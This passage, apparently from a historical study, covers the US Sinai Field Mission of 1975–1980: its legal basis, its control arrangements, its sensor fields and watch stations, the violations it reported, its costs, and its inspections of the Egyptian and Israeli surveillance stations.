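The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 94-110* (1975) is little more than a page long, and most of it consists of conditions. Besides requiring removal in wartime, it let Congress order the Americans home if it decided they were in danger or no longer needed. Congress could do this by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the president cannot veto. Only volunteers could serve. The president had to report at least every six months on how to end or reduce the American role by using other countries' citizens or better technology,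 and committees had to hold hearings on each report. House members added a clause on the floor making clear that the president gained no new power to send troops into hostilities.

In its memorandum to Ford, reproduced in the White House's *United States Participation in a Sinai Early-warning System* (1975), the budget office noted that the Justice Department usually opposed concurrent-resolution clauses because they bypassed the president's part in making law. State Department witnesses had told the House committee they did not object to this one. The administration needed the vote quickly, and the Proposal already allowed withdrawal on the same two grounds. But the Proposal had not specified who in the United States government would judge whether those grounds were met, and Congress had now ensured that the president would not be the only one who could.

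### Control in Washington

In mid-September, while Congress was still debating, *National Security Study Memorandum 230* (Kissinger, 1975) gave the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and the government's aid agency one week to work out how to organise the mission, but the work took three weeks. Robert Oakley of the National Security Council and Frank Wisner of the State Department drafted the study and proposed that a single official in Washington run the mission with policy guidance from the State Department.

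According to the official history, Kissinger thought that State Department control would make the mission look too much like an instrument of American policy and undermine its neutrality. He also expected other departments to cooperate more readily if they shared in the decisions. He instead proposed a board from several agencies and a director who would report to the president through the national security adviser. Ford approved this on 14 November in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 313* (1975).

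This may have done little for neutrality. Kissinger was both Secretary of State and national security adviser when he recommended it, so either arrangement would have left the mission under him. Ford gave the adviser's post to Brent Scowcroft in early November, but the executive order he signed in January 1976 still put the mission under the "continuous supervision and general direction" of the Secretary of State. State Department officials did much of the planning, and a Foreign Service officer, Nicholas Thorne, ran the field mission. The new board also included the Defense Department and the CIA, whose serving staff could not work at the passes. The arrangement more clearly helped interagency cooperation, since the mission had to borrow sensors, radios and specialists from across the government within three months.

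### Soldiers and intelligence officers

Vannoni and McManaway both attribute the bar on serving military and intelligence staff to Congress. But the law, like the Proposal, refers only to civilian personnel, which can include intelligence officers.

The bar came from statements that officials and legislators had made about the law. Administration witnesses testified that they did not intend to send anyone then working for the CIA or a similar agency. The House committee's report, which is in the White House's *Middle East (1)* (1975), stated an "expectation" that no American at the passes would be an employee of an intelligence agency. On 10 November the State Department's acting legal adviser, George Aldrich, made it a rule, relying on these statements, the congressional debates, and the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which limits the president's power to send forces into hostilities. The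 rule barred serving military, intelligence and Defense Department personnel from taking part in operating the system. Retired personnel could take part if they had left before 13 October 1975, the day Ford signed the law, and had not retired in order to go to the Sinai. McManaway remembered the condition as retirement "at least a year" earlier, but he was speaking in 1993, and the official history is probably more reliable.

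Aldrich also distinguished between operating the system and establishing it. Serving personnel could help set it up in the Sinai until the mission's official work began. The planners used this exception almost at once. The survey team that reached Cairo on 3 December to choose the sites included a Marine colonel and an Army sensor specialist. Charles Stiles of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, led the team's technical group. The planners explained that these people had the right experience and were available immediately. They told the chairmen of the two foreign affairs committees about the team as a courtesy.

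This was within the ruling, but it fit awkwardly with the rule's purpose. The House committee wanted Egypt and Israel to see the Americans as peacekeepers, not spies, and an eavesdropping specialist was now surveying ground between the two sides' listening posts. The Pentagon was more careful in February, when the Air Force lent the mission communications vans. Air Force technicians could legally have gone to the passes to set up the vans, but the Pentagon kept them in Tel Aviv, and they talked the civilians at the camp through the work over an emergency link.

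The bar also largely decided who would do the daily work, because no government agency outside the Defense Department and the CIA had enough people who could run a sensor system. So the mission hired a private company, E-Systems of Dallas, to run the watch stations and the camp. About 28 government employees, all volunteers from the State Department and the aid and information agencies, were to manage the mission, handle secure communications and deal with the two surveillance stations.

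### The western sensor fields

Israel's request to move the western sensor fields reopened a question that the Geneva talks had settled. Egypt accepted all the sites the survey team chose. Israel accepted the camp and the watch stations but wanted the western fields about three miles (5 km) closer to Egypt, where the pass roads met the main north–south road. The Israelis argued that this would be symmetrical, because the new Egyptian surveillance station stood almost on Israel's edge of the buffer zone. It would also give them slightly earlier warning, which they would need if the UN force ever withdrew.

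On instructions from Washington, Thorne told Peres that the two parties had agreed at Geneva on the locations and that only minor technical adjustments were possible. The Americans objected that the Proposal did not allow strategic warning. They also saw no technical reason for the move and no real military gain from it.

The objection about strategic warning is weak, because a column of tanks moving at 20 miles an hour covers three miles in nine minutes, and sensors at the road junctions would still have detected only vehicles already inside the buffer zone. The Protocol let the United States work out changes of location with the parties if experience suggested them, but nobody had any experience of the system yet, and Egypt had accepted the sites as they were. If the Americans had moved the sensors towards one army because the other asked, they would have taken a side from the start.

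Because of the refusal, the monitored area touched the Israeli front line in the east but stopped about five miles (8 km) short of the Egyptian line in the west. An Israeli patrol that strayed over its line immediately entered the American area, but an Egyptian patrol could enter the buffer zone without coming near a sensor.

### An all-American staff

Congress had asked for regular reports on replacing Americans with other nationals. The House committee accepted that both sides trusted the United States in particular, but it hoped that a better political climate would eventually let other countries join. A mixed staff would also have put fewer Americans at risk.

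The mission first considered hiring local Bedouin for cleaning and unskilled work. Each would have needed a UN health certificate and security clearance from both Egypt and Israel, which the mission decided was impractical. In April 1977 C. William Kontos, who directed the mission from Washington, asked senior Egyptian and Israeli officials about using citizens of third countries. He proposed them only for certain support jobs, not for the sensors or the surveillance stations.

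Both governments rejected the use of foreign staff. They told Kontos that the mission had succeeded largely because everyone in it was American. They expected security problems and thought they would have to negotiate the legal status of foreign staff separately with each country that supplied them. The difficulty was real, since Israel was already restricting the movements of several UN contingents because of their nationality. Officials on both sides also objected that foreign staff would change part of Sinai II. Once one term changed, either party might ask to change others.

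## The sensor fields and watch stations, built in 1976

The Americans had to be watching the passes by 22 February 1976, when Israel was due to finish withdrawing its army to the eastern end of the passes. By mid-December 1975 they had chosen the sites but had no contractor or sensors. Awarding a contract of this size by competition normally took six to eight months, but the planners did it in about six weeks, partly because few American firms were qualified to bid. Six firms bid, and E-Systems signed a preliminary contract on 16 January.

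The planners had no time to design new detectors, so they used what the government already had in stock. They compared the Defense Department's inventories with the survey team's notes on terrain, soil and animals, and chose the combination that seemed to suit the passes best. According to *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, American forces had used most of these sensor types in Southeast Asia.

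An advance party of 31 people landed in Tel Aviv on 20 January, and work in the desert began three days later. Israeli engineers cleared the mines, and construction crews often worked at night under floodlights. Four specialists from an Army laboratory followed the mine-clearing squads and installed all four sensor fields in four days. Meanwhile, 30 E-Systems technicians trained in sensor operation in Virginia. The system reached full surveillance at 5 p.m. on 19 February, 28 days after the work began and three days ahead of the deadline.

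Until the permanent camp was ready on 1 July, the staff lived in fibreglass huts that let in dust and sometimes reached 105°F (41°C) inside. The new buildings were 35-ton concrete rooms that the construction subcontractor had in stock, originally intended for a motel in Florida. In ADST's *Like Star Wars and Fiddler on the Roof* (2014), Russell Sveda, a liaison officer who arrived in December 1977, places the unbuilt motel near El Paso, Texas, but the official history and Vannoni both place it in Florida. Starting up the mission cost $21 million.

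The rush to build left a gap in the layout. According to Vannoni, the planners meant the base camp to overlook the western entrance of the Giddi Pass, so that the entrance would not need its own watch station. The survey team had marked the spot with rocks, but in January the builders could not find them. The ground was poor for building anyway, so they put the camp further east, out of sight of the entrance. They had neither the time nor the supplies for a fourth watch station, so the western Giddi field had sensors but nobody watching to see what set them off.

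### The layout

The mission monitored about 240 square miles (620 km²), with a sensor field at each end of each pass. Each field had at least two strings of sensors, usually several thousand metres long, laid across the pass and along its roads and trails. Watch stations stood above three of the four fields: Giddi East, Mitla East and Mitla West. They were roughly 10, 20 and 30 km from the base camp, respectively. Vannoni estimates there were 200 to 300 sensors in all, but nobody recorded the exact number.

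The mission also put a few sensors on the approaches to the Egyptian and Israeli surveillance stations, on minor roads between the passes, and at a former Israeli tank maintenance park. With the sensors on the approach roads, the camp could alert the American at a station's gate that something was coming. But when a minor field produced an alarm, a patrol had to drive out from the camp to find the cause, which took 15 to 45 minutes.

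### The detectors and their ranges

Most of the detectors were seismic sensors called MINISID III, short for Miniature Seismic Intrusion Detector. Each had a geophone, which turns ground vibrations into an electrical signal, connected by a short cable to a battery-powered radio unit weighing about 4 kg. The sensor's U.S. Army manual, *TM 5-6350-255-13*, tells the installer to press the geophone's spike firmly into the ground, keep it vertical, and cover it with at least 15 cm of soil.

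The dry, sandy ground carried vibrations so well that the sensors detected vehicles at up to 500 metres instead of the specified 300, and people at up to 50 metres instead of 30. Roberts told ADST that they could detect a tank or heavy vehicle at a mile or more, and even a rabbit if it came close. Technicians could make them more sensitive, but then the wind could set them off by tugging at the roots of desert plants.

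Vannoni reports that the mission began with seismic sensors alone and added the other types over time, both as backups and to help identify what had caused an alarm:

| Detector | What it responded to | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic sensor | Vibrations in the ground | Vehicles to 500 m, people to 50 m |
| Acoustic unit | Sound | Vehicles to 100 m, people to 30 m |
| Magnetic sensor | Moving iron or steel | A medium truck at 15 to 20 m, a person with a rifle at 3 to 4 m |
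| Strain cable | Pressure on the ground above it | The length of the cable, up to several hundred metres |
| Infrared detector | Anything crossing a road or path | A gap 3 to 17 m wide |
| Video camera | Visible movement, with a spotlight at night | The western Giddi field |

The seismic sensors stood in strings of three at right angles to the road. A light vehicle might shake the ground enough to trigger only the nearest sensor, while a heavy one also triggered the two further away, so the operator could roughly estimate a vehicle's weight from the number of sensors that responded. The order in which successive strings responded gave the vehicle's direction, and the time between them gave its speed. For example, if two strings 500 metres apart responded one minute apart, the vehicle was moving at 30 km/h.

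This method worked best for vehicles on the road, where the distance to each sensor was known. A jeep crossing open ground could pass close to an outer sensor and would presumably look heavier than it was.

The acoustic unit was a microphone attached to a few of the seismic sensors. It shared the sensor's battery and radio, and it stayed off until the sensor had responded three times within 20 seconds. It then transmitted 15 seconds of sound to the watch station, where the operator could try to recognise an engine or footsteps. Vannoni does not explain the three-response rule, but it would have saved battery power and kept isolated tremors from switching on the microphone.

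The magnetic sensor helped distinguish a person carrying a rifle from an animal. Both can shake the ground in much the same way, but only the rifle disturbs the earth's magnetic field. The sensor's range for detecting people was so short, though, that it was useful only beside a track they were likely to take.

The strain cable was a thin coaxial cable under a road or trail. When something crossed it, the pressure produced a signal proportional to the weight, and a nearby seismic unit transmitted an alarm.

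The sources disagree about how the infrared detector worked. Vannoni describes a transmitter and receiver with two parallel beams across the road. The official history describes a passive device with two fields of view that sensed the difference in temperature between an intruder and the background. Either design would show which way an intruder was moving, because the intruder would cross one beam or field of view before the other.

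### From a vibration to a report

Suppose a column of army trucks drives east into the Mitla Pass from the Egyptian side without permission. When the first truck comes within a few hundred metres of a seismic sensor, the sensor sends a radio signal to the Mitla West watch station, where a chart recorder marks it on a strip of paper. More marks appear as the column passes more strings of sensors, and one of the two technicians on duty uses them to estimate the number of vehicles and their size, speed and direction.

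The marks showed the technician where to look. By day, an observer at the station could identify a vehicle up to 20 km away if the air was clear. Dial Torgerson, a journalist who visited the mission in 1976, reported that the telescope could show the notches on a fence post 18 miles away (Torgerson, in *Camels not deterred by surveillance*). But the telescope had a narrow field of view, was affected by heat haze and was hard to keep on a moving object, so the observers relied heavily on large binoculars. At night they used an image intensifier, which made faint moonlight or starlight 50,000 times brighter. With it they could identify vehicles at up to 5 km and see a person at 1 km.

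The technician also had to work out whose trucks they were. About 6,000 vehicles a month passed through the sensor fields, nearly all with permission. Many came from the same manufacturers, so observers identified them mainly by their markings. If an observer could not identify a column, the nearest UN unit sent a patrol to intercept it.

The technician reports the trucks to the base camp by radio and sends a written copy by teletype, a machine that sends and prints typed messages. UN checkpoints notify the camp of each authorised convoy, so the duty officer, an American Foreign Service officer, can check whether the trucks belong to one. If they don't, the officer prepares and signs a report in English. E-Systems employees can help with reports but do not sign them.

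The operators copied the report onto several teletype machines and sent it at the same time to the Egyptian war ministry in Cairo, the Israeli defence ministry's liaison office in Jerusalem, the UN's chief coordinator in Jerusalem, the headquarters of UNEF II at Ismailia, and the American missions in Egypt and Israel. The planners preferred teletype to the telephone because a written record left less room for misunderstanding.

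All this could take as little as five minutes. At 20 miles an hour, the trucks would cover less than two miles in that time, and they would need almost an hour to drive the 18.6 miles through the pass, so both governments would know about the column long before it came out.

A UN patrol, bad weather or a broken link could delay the report. Power failures at a relay site under Egyptian control sometimes cut the alert line to Cairo, until the mission installed two wind-driven generators at the site. The mission also had great difficulty getting permission from both sides to mount its relays on existing towers and buildings, even though the relays carried reports to the country that owned those structures.

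The two technicians at each station worked 12-hour shifts, according to the official history and Torgerson. Vannoni gives 24 hours, but the other two accounts date from the time of the mission and are probably right.

In February 1978 the mission added a large map of the area to the operations room at the base camp. Small bulbs on it lit up wherever a sensor responded, so the duty officer could follow an intruder's path without waiting for a watch station to read its charts. Vannoni thinks the staff used the map mainly for briefings and as a backup, and the watch stations kept making paper charts until the mission ended.

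### Old equipment and open signals

In his memoirs, which Vannoni quotes, General Siilasvuo, the UN's chief coordinator, called the American apparatus "surprisingly modest and old-fashioned" and said that Israel's own devices at Giddi were far more advanced. He also thought the mission added very little security, since it covered a tiny part of the desert and was not on the best hills for observation.

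Vannoni replies that the sensors' simplicity was an advantage. They were standard, unclassified models that the United States could legally export, so Egypt and Israel could find out how they worked. Newer equipment might have made both governments wonder what else it was collecting. This argument is persuasive, but it probably makes the choice sound more deliberate than it was, since the planners had a two-month deadline and had to use existing equipment anyway. Siilasvuo also compares the sensors with equipment for strategic warning. The Israeli station could see only part of the Giddi Pass and none of the Mitla.

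Neither the sensors' signals to the watch stations nor the mission's alert messages to the governments and the UN were encrypted. Egypt and Israel both had listening stations beside the Giddi Pass, so they could presumably have picked up some of the sensor signals and compared them with what the Americans reported. Vannoni does not mention either side doing so. But the mission also had a separate encrypted link to Washington, and neither government could check what the Americans sent over it.

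Open signals also carried a risk, because someone who knew the sensors' radio codes might have transmitted false alarms or jammed real ones. The observers provided some protection against false alarms, because they would have looked for the vehicles and found none. They might also have seen vehicles that the sensors failed to report, but only if they happened to be looking.

The sensors had no tamper alarms. The ordinary Army model had a circuit to protect it from capture. According to the U.S. Army manual, the circuit sent a pulse that disabled an armed sensor if someone removed its caps or if the battery voltage dropped from 28 to about 19 volts. Technicians switched this circuit off for the Sinai. Vannoni does not explain why, but the equipment was not secret, and the maintenance staff had to open it to change the batteries.

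As a result, someone could have dug up a sensor or cut its cable without setting off an alarm. The watch station would have received no signal, just as when nothing was moving. The operators could not check a sensor's condition remotely, so from time to time the staff walked and drove through the fields to see whether the sensors responded. Getting a large convoy through would still have required disabling several strings, and at three of the four fields this would have had to be done within sight of a watch station.

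E-Systems destroyed the paper charts after 30 days, except those from open incidents, which it kept until the incident was closed. The Americans therefore did not build up a permanent record of each side's movements. This may have made the system easier to accept, though the reason for the rule could equally have been a shortage of storage space. But if a government complained after two months about something the mission had not reported, nobody could go back to the charts to look for an intrusion that the operators had missed.

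### Faults and false triggers

Internal maintenance reports show that about 5 per cent of the sensor equipment failed between 22 February and 30 August 1976. If the mission had 200 to 300 sensors, that was roughly 10 to 15 failures. Each field had enough sensors to keep working if one failed, and staff replaced broken units from stock within 24 hours.

With standard batteries, which the Army manual rates for at least 30 days, technicians would have had to visit every sensor about once a month. The Army laboratory adapted the sensors to longer-lasting batteries. According to the official history, these were designed to last up to 18 months; Vannoni gives about 12 months.

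Some sensors went missing because of the rush in February. Under the U.S. Army manual, the installer must record the location of each sensor, but the first map of the Sinai fields was not clear enough for maintenance crews to find them all. The mission remapped the fields and gave up a few sensors as lost.

Rodents were another problem. Attracted by salt from the technicians' dried sweat, they gnawed the electrical connectors, causing false alarms and failures. The damage fell sharply once the technicians began wearing gloves.

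Heavy winter fog sometimes triggered sensors, and it also blinded the observers. Dust storms blinded both the observers and the camera. Poor visibility was perhaps the most serious technical weakness, because the mission depended on people to identify whatever the sensors detected. An Army laboratory supplied a prototype infrared imager to see through fog and dust, but the mission removed it because it was too fragile for the desert. The mission tested two newer thermal imagers in 1978 but did not buy them, because they would not have arrived much before the work at the passes was due to end.

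Animals made identification harder. A mission official told Torgerson that the staff could recognise camels by their speed, which they read from the spacing of the marks on the chart. Sveda told ADST that the system could tell a camel, a jeep and a rabbit apart. Vannoni, however, says that grazing camels and gazelle herds could produce the same seismic signal as people on foot. The operators probably recognised a camel walking steadily along a trail, but a herd wandering around a sensor would have been much harder to interpret. The official history says that most of the sensors could only detect movement, and that models able to classify what they detected were still under development.

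The camels usually belonged to Bedouin, whose traditional routes crossed the passes. Egypt and Israel had made no arrangement for them in Sinai II. In December 1976, at the end of the dry season, Thorne said that 30 to 40 had come through in one week, looking for water. UN soldiers were supposed to escort them out, but the Ghanaian battalion had been there only two months and often lost them among the caves. The Americans worried that someone with a grudge might attack an isolated watch station, or that terrorists might disguise themselves as Bedouin. Once, when the staff tried to move a camel out of a restricted area, a Bedouin fired a warning shot, and they left the camel where it was.

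The Bedouin also stole batteries. The television camera at the western Giddi field ran on 12-volt car batteries, which could also power the Bedouin's portable televisions. The mission built a locked box and a fence and put up a loudspeaker to scare thieves away. At least once, people threw rocks at the camera and its solar panels.

The staff nonetheless told GAO's auditors in the spring of 1977 that the equipment had given them no technical problems and needed little training to operate. Since there had been some faults, they probably meant that none had stopped the system from working.

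Roberts thought the main early difficulty was identifying what had set off the sensors. The planners had expected tanks, attack aircraft and large groups of soldiers, which an observer would easily recognise. Instead, the sensors picked up a light vehicle or two, a few people on foot, or some camels. Reporting a violation without naming its cause would have raised more alarm than it settled, so the mission sent its own people to look, sometimes at night, which Roberts called scary and actually dangerous.

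### The 1977 study

Early in 1977 the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit company that gave the mission technical advice, studied how the system could work better with fewer people and at a lower cost. The study, which Vannoni summarises, compared four alternatives to the existing layout:

| Option | How it would detect intruders | How it would identify them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ground sensors, with all staff at one centre | A vehicle or aircraft would go to each alarm | More staff and higher costs |
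| 2 | Ground sensors, with all staff at one centre | Remote-controlled day and night cameras | Better and cheaper, with fewer staff, if in use for more than two years |
| 3 | Radar instead of ground sensors | Observers at the watch stations | Almost no advantage, at a higher cost |
| 4 | Radar, with all staff at one centre | Remote-controlled day and night cameras | Better and cheaper, with fewer staff, if in use for more than two years |

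Option 1 would have failed because of the authorised traffic. Six thousand vehicles a month is about one every seven minutes, and a patrol could need 15 minutes or more to reach the site of an alarm. Under option 3, radar would probably have worked better in bad weather, but the observers would still have needed to see a vehicle to identify it.

The mission rejected any major change but borrowed from option 2. According to the official history, the study led to the map of lights at the base camp and the camera at the western Giddi field. The camera was fully working by June 1978. Vannoni dates it to 1977, which may be when the first version went up. Roberts remembered cameras over most of the sensor fields, but the other two accounts describe only this one. In its first year, the camera cost no more than building and staffing a fourth watch station would have, and it cost less after that.

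Options 2 and 4 looked better in theory, but they would have saved money only after two years, and a new peace agreement could have ended the mission's work at any time. This caution turned out to be sensible, because if the new equipment had taken as long to install as the camera did, it would have been in use for only about 19 months before monitoring of the passes stopped in January 1980.

Replacing the observers would not have removed the need for support staff either. In 1978, only 34 of the 138 E-Systems employees worked on operations, such as staffing the watch stations and checking the sensor fields. The other 104 handled support and maintenance. A smaller team of observers would have needed somewhat less support, but the camp would still have needed water, power, kitchens and vehicle repairs.

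The Defense Department had advised at the start that the fields could run remotely, with no watch stations and far fewer than 200 people, but the parties wanted Americans on the spot. GAO, as quoted by Vannoni, concluded that the surveillance, inspection and reporting were "of secondary importance to the actual American presence in the area". That explains why nobody hurried to remove the watch stations, but it undervalues the observers' work. Until the camera arrived, reports from the western Giddi field, the only one without a watch station, were slower and less accurate than those from the other three.

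## What the mission detected and what it achieved, 1976 to 1980

The Sinai Field Mission watched the passes for 1,433 days, from 22 February 1976 to 25 January 1980, and reported 90 violations, or about one every 16 days. It attributed 67 of them to Israel and 2 to Egypt. Another 19 were flights by aircraft it could not identify, and the other 2 were entries by unidentified people. According to *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, all 90 were minor and none showed hostile intent.

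The sensors went off far more often than that, an average of 200 times a day according to Vannoni. The official history also gives 200 a day, but as a count of vehicles and other objects. That is probably more accurate, because it matches the 6,000 vehicles that drove through the sensor fields each month. One truck would have set off several sensors as it passed, so the number of separate signals must have been higher.

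Nearly all of what the mission detected was permitted traffic, such as UN patrols, the mission's own cars, and convoys on their way to the surveillance stations. The sensors also picked up earth tremors, sonic booms, artillery practice outside the buffer zone, road repairs, and UN soldiers jogging through the passes.

The Bedouin hardly appear among the 90 violations, although they crossed the area all the time. Some of them were smuggling hashish. Wayne White, a liaison officer in 1978 and 1979, told ADST that he once came upon at least 20 camels loaded with it. The law review article *Keeping the Peace Between Egypt and Israel, 1973–1980* (1980) notes that the mission defined its duty in early reports to Congress as reporting any unauthorised movement, but later used a narrower definition. The article suggests that reporting every stray herder had proved impractical. The 90 violations are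 therefore only those the mission thought worth reporting to the two governments.

### Why Israel had 67 violations and Egypt 2

Geography explains much of the difference, because the monitored area reached the Israeli front line but stopped well short of the Egyptian one. The Israeli limited-force zone also narrowed to almost nothing near the Giddi East watch station, so ordinary Israeli units were very close to the buffer zone. At first, nobody had clearly marked the lines on the ground.

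Many of the violations were in the air, and there too Israel was closer. A member of the mission told the author of *Keeping the Peace* that the Israeli airfield at Bir Gafgafa, right beside the monitored area, made stray flights more likely. Two presidential messages show roughly when the violations occurred. Carter (1977), in *Fourth Message to Congress Transmitting a Report on U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, gave a total of some 40 by October 1977. Carter (1978), in *Fifth Message to Congress Transmitting a Report on U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, added 22 over the next six months, every one of them an unauthorised overflight. That leaves about 28 for the rest of the mission's time at the passes:

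| Period | Violations reported | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| February 1976 to October 1977 | about 40 | 2.0 |
| October 1977 to April 1978 | 22 | 3.7 |
| April 1978 to January 1980 | about 28 | 1.3 |

The monthly rate of violations was highest in the half-year when Sadat first visited Jerusalem, in November 1977, and relations were improving quickly, so more violations evidently did not mean more hostility.

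Ground sensors were little help with these flights. A low aircraft could shake the ground enough to trigger them, but they could not show whether a pilot had left the middle line of the buffer zone or made more passes than allowed. According to White, the liaison officers went outside with compasses, timed the aircraft and took bearings on it, and the base camp combined their readings to work out its course. The officers had practised for one day on a golf course in Virginia, and their accuracy varied widely. One officer at the Egyptian station had scratched the compass points into the wet concrete of the front steps so he would not need a compass. Kontos, the mission's director in Washington, admitted that the mission handled air violations less well than ground violations. Some of the flights it attributed to Israel may therefore be less certain than the official figures suggest.

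Mission staff also thought that Israelis broke the rules more often. Roberts, the deputy director, said that Israelis would drive jeeps into the desert, past barriers and warning signs, for a picnic or to test the system, while Egyptians tended to obey restrictions. Such generalisations about nations are weak evidence, but at least one Israeli agreed. Sveda, another liaison officer, recalled an Israeli general who compared his countrymen to people who see a "Wet Paint" sign and have to touch the bench. The general said Israel was too small to take the monitoring on trust, so it had to check that the Americans were watching. Egypt had less reason to probe. Roberts thought its one interest was to get the Sinai back, which was happening in stages as long as the agreement held.

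The two totals therefore cannot show which country kept the agreement better. In 1977 the Israeli press accused Egypt of breaking it in parts of the Sinai that the UN was responsible for monitoring, so the mission's figures do not include those alleged violations. *Keeping the Peace* cites a *Jerusalem Post* editorial from that September, which conceded that the Egyptian activities posed no military threat but said they were steadily eroding Israeli confidence. Egypt's two recorded violations both involved prohibited weapons, which were arguably more serious than a jeep crossing an unmarked line.

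The mission's staff remembered different numbers. Roberts recalled 71 Israeli violations by the time he left, and Sveda recalled 80. Both men may have counted unidentified aircraft as Israeli. Roberts also remembered declaring a violation when Egyptian supply trucks broke down and reached their station after closing time. That incident cannot be one of the two official violations if both of those concerned weapons.

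### Activations and dollars per violation

At 200 a day, the sensors would have registered about 287,000 events in 1,433 days, or roughly 3,200 for every violation. In most cases something had driven or walked past, so the alarm was not false, and the operators then had to work out whether it had permission. The fair test of the mission's accuracy would be how many of its reports to Cairo and Jerusalem were wrong and how many violations it failed to report, but no source gives either number.

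The mission probably missed some violations. Sveda's Israeli general told the Americans that they had "missed a lot of violations". He may have been teasing them, but White describes a likely example. In the winter of 1978–79, during a three-day storm with winds of 50 miles an hour, Israelis went about a mile into the buffer zone. The mission learned of it because an Argentine officer with the UN found their tracks. White does not say whether their route passed near a sensor field, so the cause may have been a gap in coverage rather than an equipment failure.

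The cost figures are just as hard to interpret. Vannoni puts the cost of monitoring the passes at $92.7 million, or about $1 million per violation, but this may be too high. GAO expected the whole mission, up to April 1982, to cost about $103 million. If both figures are right, only about $10 million was left for more than two years of inspections by leased helicopter, although the mission had already been costing about $11 million a year without helicopters. The mission had committed $29.7 million by September 1976. If each later year at the passes cost $11 million to $12 million, the total up to January 1980 was closer to $70 million, or a little under $800,000 per violation.

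Neither ratio measures what the mission was worth. If the mission had deterred every intrusion, it would have had no violations to report, and the cost per violation would have been infinite. If more Israeli picnickers had entered the buffer zone, both ratios would have improved. Egypt and Israel wanted to know that no army was in the passes, and the mission gave them that information on quiet days too. The ratios also compare the sensors and the whole budget with violations that people found without any sensor, including the overflights, and weapons that the Americans discovered at the surveillance stations.

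### Checking the surveillance stations

Each surveillance station covered about two square miles, and much of the Israeli one was underground. An American Foreign Service officer was on duty at each gate day and night, sharing a small cabin with an Egyptian or Israeli counterpart. Together they counted the people, vehicles and weapons in each convoy and compared them with an inventory from the first inspection. When the Egyptians sent a large share of their station's rifles back to Cairo for refitting, White wrote down each rifle's serial number.

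A small team led by a senior mission officer inspected each station about once a month. The team usually gave at least a day's notice, but it could arrive unannounced, stay as long as it wanted and look at any part of the site. The Americans did not routinely watch the perimeter because the terrain was too rough for anyone to bring in much equipment except by the road.

Both governments treated their listening equipment as secret. The inspectors could make sure that the station had no prohibited military capability, but they had no authority to ask about the equipment's range or find out what else it could do.

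Mission staff believed that Israel had removed its most sensitive equipment before the agreement took effect. Vannoni agrees, reasoning that Israel would not have wanted regular visitors to see it. Neither he nor the staff offer direct evidence, and the inspectors could not tell what was missing. Kontos, however, thought the Israeli post was full of the latest listening and detecting equipment. If Israel did remove its best devices, it gave up some of its own early warning because it did not trust the limits on the inspectors to protect its secrets.

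During an inspection of the Israeli station on the first day, 22 February 1976, the director found several weapons that he considered prohibited. They were gone when the Americans returned three days later, but a later incident, which Roberts described to ADST, suggests that the Israelis had kept others hidden.

One morning the American at the Israeli gate went to greet the driver of a pickup truck bringing the guards their food. Beside the pots he saw a bazooka, a shoulder-fired anti-tank weapon. He pointed it out, and the driver drove off. The station's commander, Colonel Dani, then produced a piece of tubing with a handle and said it was a practice model that anyone could have mistaken for a real bazooka. But the American, a former Marine who had served in Vietnam, had been standing less than four feet away.

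Roberts was in charge because Thorne, the director, was in Jerusalem. With Thorne's approval, he closed the station until the Israelis handed over the bazooka. It was noon on a Friday, and about 100 Israelis were waiting to go home for the Sabbath while about 100 more were on their way to replace them. Roberts persuaded the staff at the UN checkpoint to hold the relief convoy while they asked for instructions. An Israeli major from a nearby base threatened to overrun the American camp and sent vehicles as far as the checkpoint. At dusk the defence ministry in Tel Aviv gave in, and the colonel brought the bazooka to the station's perimeter.

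Much later, Roberts learned that senior Israelis had known about the bazooka. Israel had stored illegal weapons at the station before the Americans arrived, in case the agreement failed. The inspectors had access to the whole site but did not find everything on it, and an officer at the gate found the bazooka only because he had gone to greet a driver.

The mission also had no written authority to close the station. Its formal job was to report violations, and it had already reported this one. Thorne chose not to ask Washington for instructions because he expected officials to look at the matter politically and tell him not to upset the Israelis. In this case, the mission could be firm with Israel only because its staff did not consult their own government.

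### Misunderstandings, tests and complaints

Early in the mission, Israeli rifle practice made the Egyptians fear that fighting had resumed, and Egyptian blasting for construction alarmed the Israelis. The Americans quickly found out what was happening and told both sides. Vannoni thinks this may have prevented serious incidents. Later, the two armies used the mission to warn each other of artillery practice, small-arms fire and manoeuvres planned near the buffer zone, although the agreement didn't require it. These warnings probably did more to keep the front calm than most of the 90 violation reports, because each army could expect the noise and the Americans could confirm its cause.

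The sensors could also help by not going off. One night, after about a year of operations, the Israeli major telephoned to say that three Egyptian helicopters were in the buffer zone and that his side would shoot them down if the Americans did not get them out. Helicopter rotors would have set off many of the sensors, but none had responded. An American watch station could see red lights far to the west, near the Suez Canal. The helicopters were about 30 miles away. Roberts's staff had no power to stop the major, so they called the Israeli surveillance station, which had been watching the same lights for some time, and asked it to tell Tel Aviv.

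Vannoni mentions operators' stories that both sides tested the system to see how well it worked and whether it was impartial. The detailed accounts are all about Israel. White said that the Israelis drove quietly up dry valleys in fog or heavy rain to see whether the Americans or the UN would notice. Roberts did not think either side wanted to wreck the system, and he welcomed even trivial violations, because each one the mission caught helped to prove that it worked. But when the mission missed a test, only the side that ran it knew, and that side learned where it could get through.

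Impartiality was harder to maintain among the contractor's staff, who fortunately could not sign violation reports. White recalled that some of the E-Systems employees from Texas openly disliked the Israelis. One night an Israeli unit on exercise accidentally fired a machine gun at the American camp for 10 or 15 minutes. In the morning, White searched the roof for bullets to support a protest and found none. One of the Texans told him he had not looked hard enough. White went back up and found more than 100 rounds, some badly corroded, that had plainly come from the staff's collections of battlefield souvenirs. It may have been a joke, and it fooled nobody, but someone in a neutral mission had planted evidence against one of the parties.

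The mission sent its reports to the Joint Commission, which met every month and, according to Vannoni, easily resolved all 90 cases. But Roberts said that the Israelis almost never acknowledged a violation. The soldiers gave their version to their officers, who backed them, and the matter went no further than the defence ministry. The Americans tried to get round this by also reporting to the prime minister's office, with little success. The Egyptians were more likely to admit a violation and cite mitigating circumstances.

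Since the commission could not rule against either side, a case was presumably resolved when nobody wanted to pursue it. This was good enough for stray jeeps and aircraft. The mission never reported a violation that gave one side a real military advantage, which would have been a much harder test.

### The dispute over the mission's value

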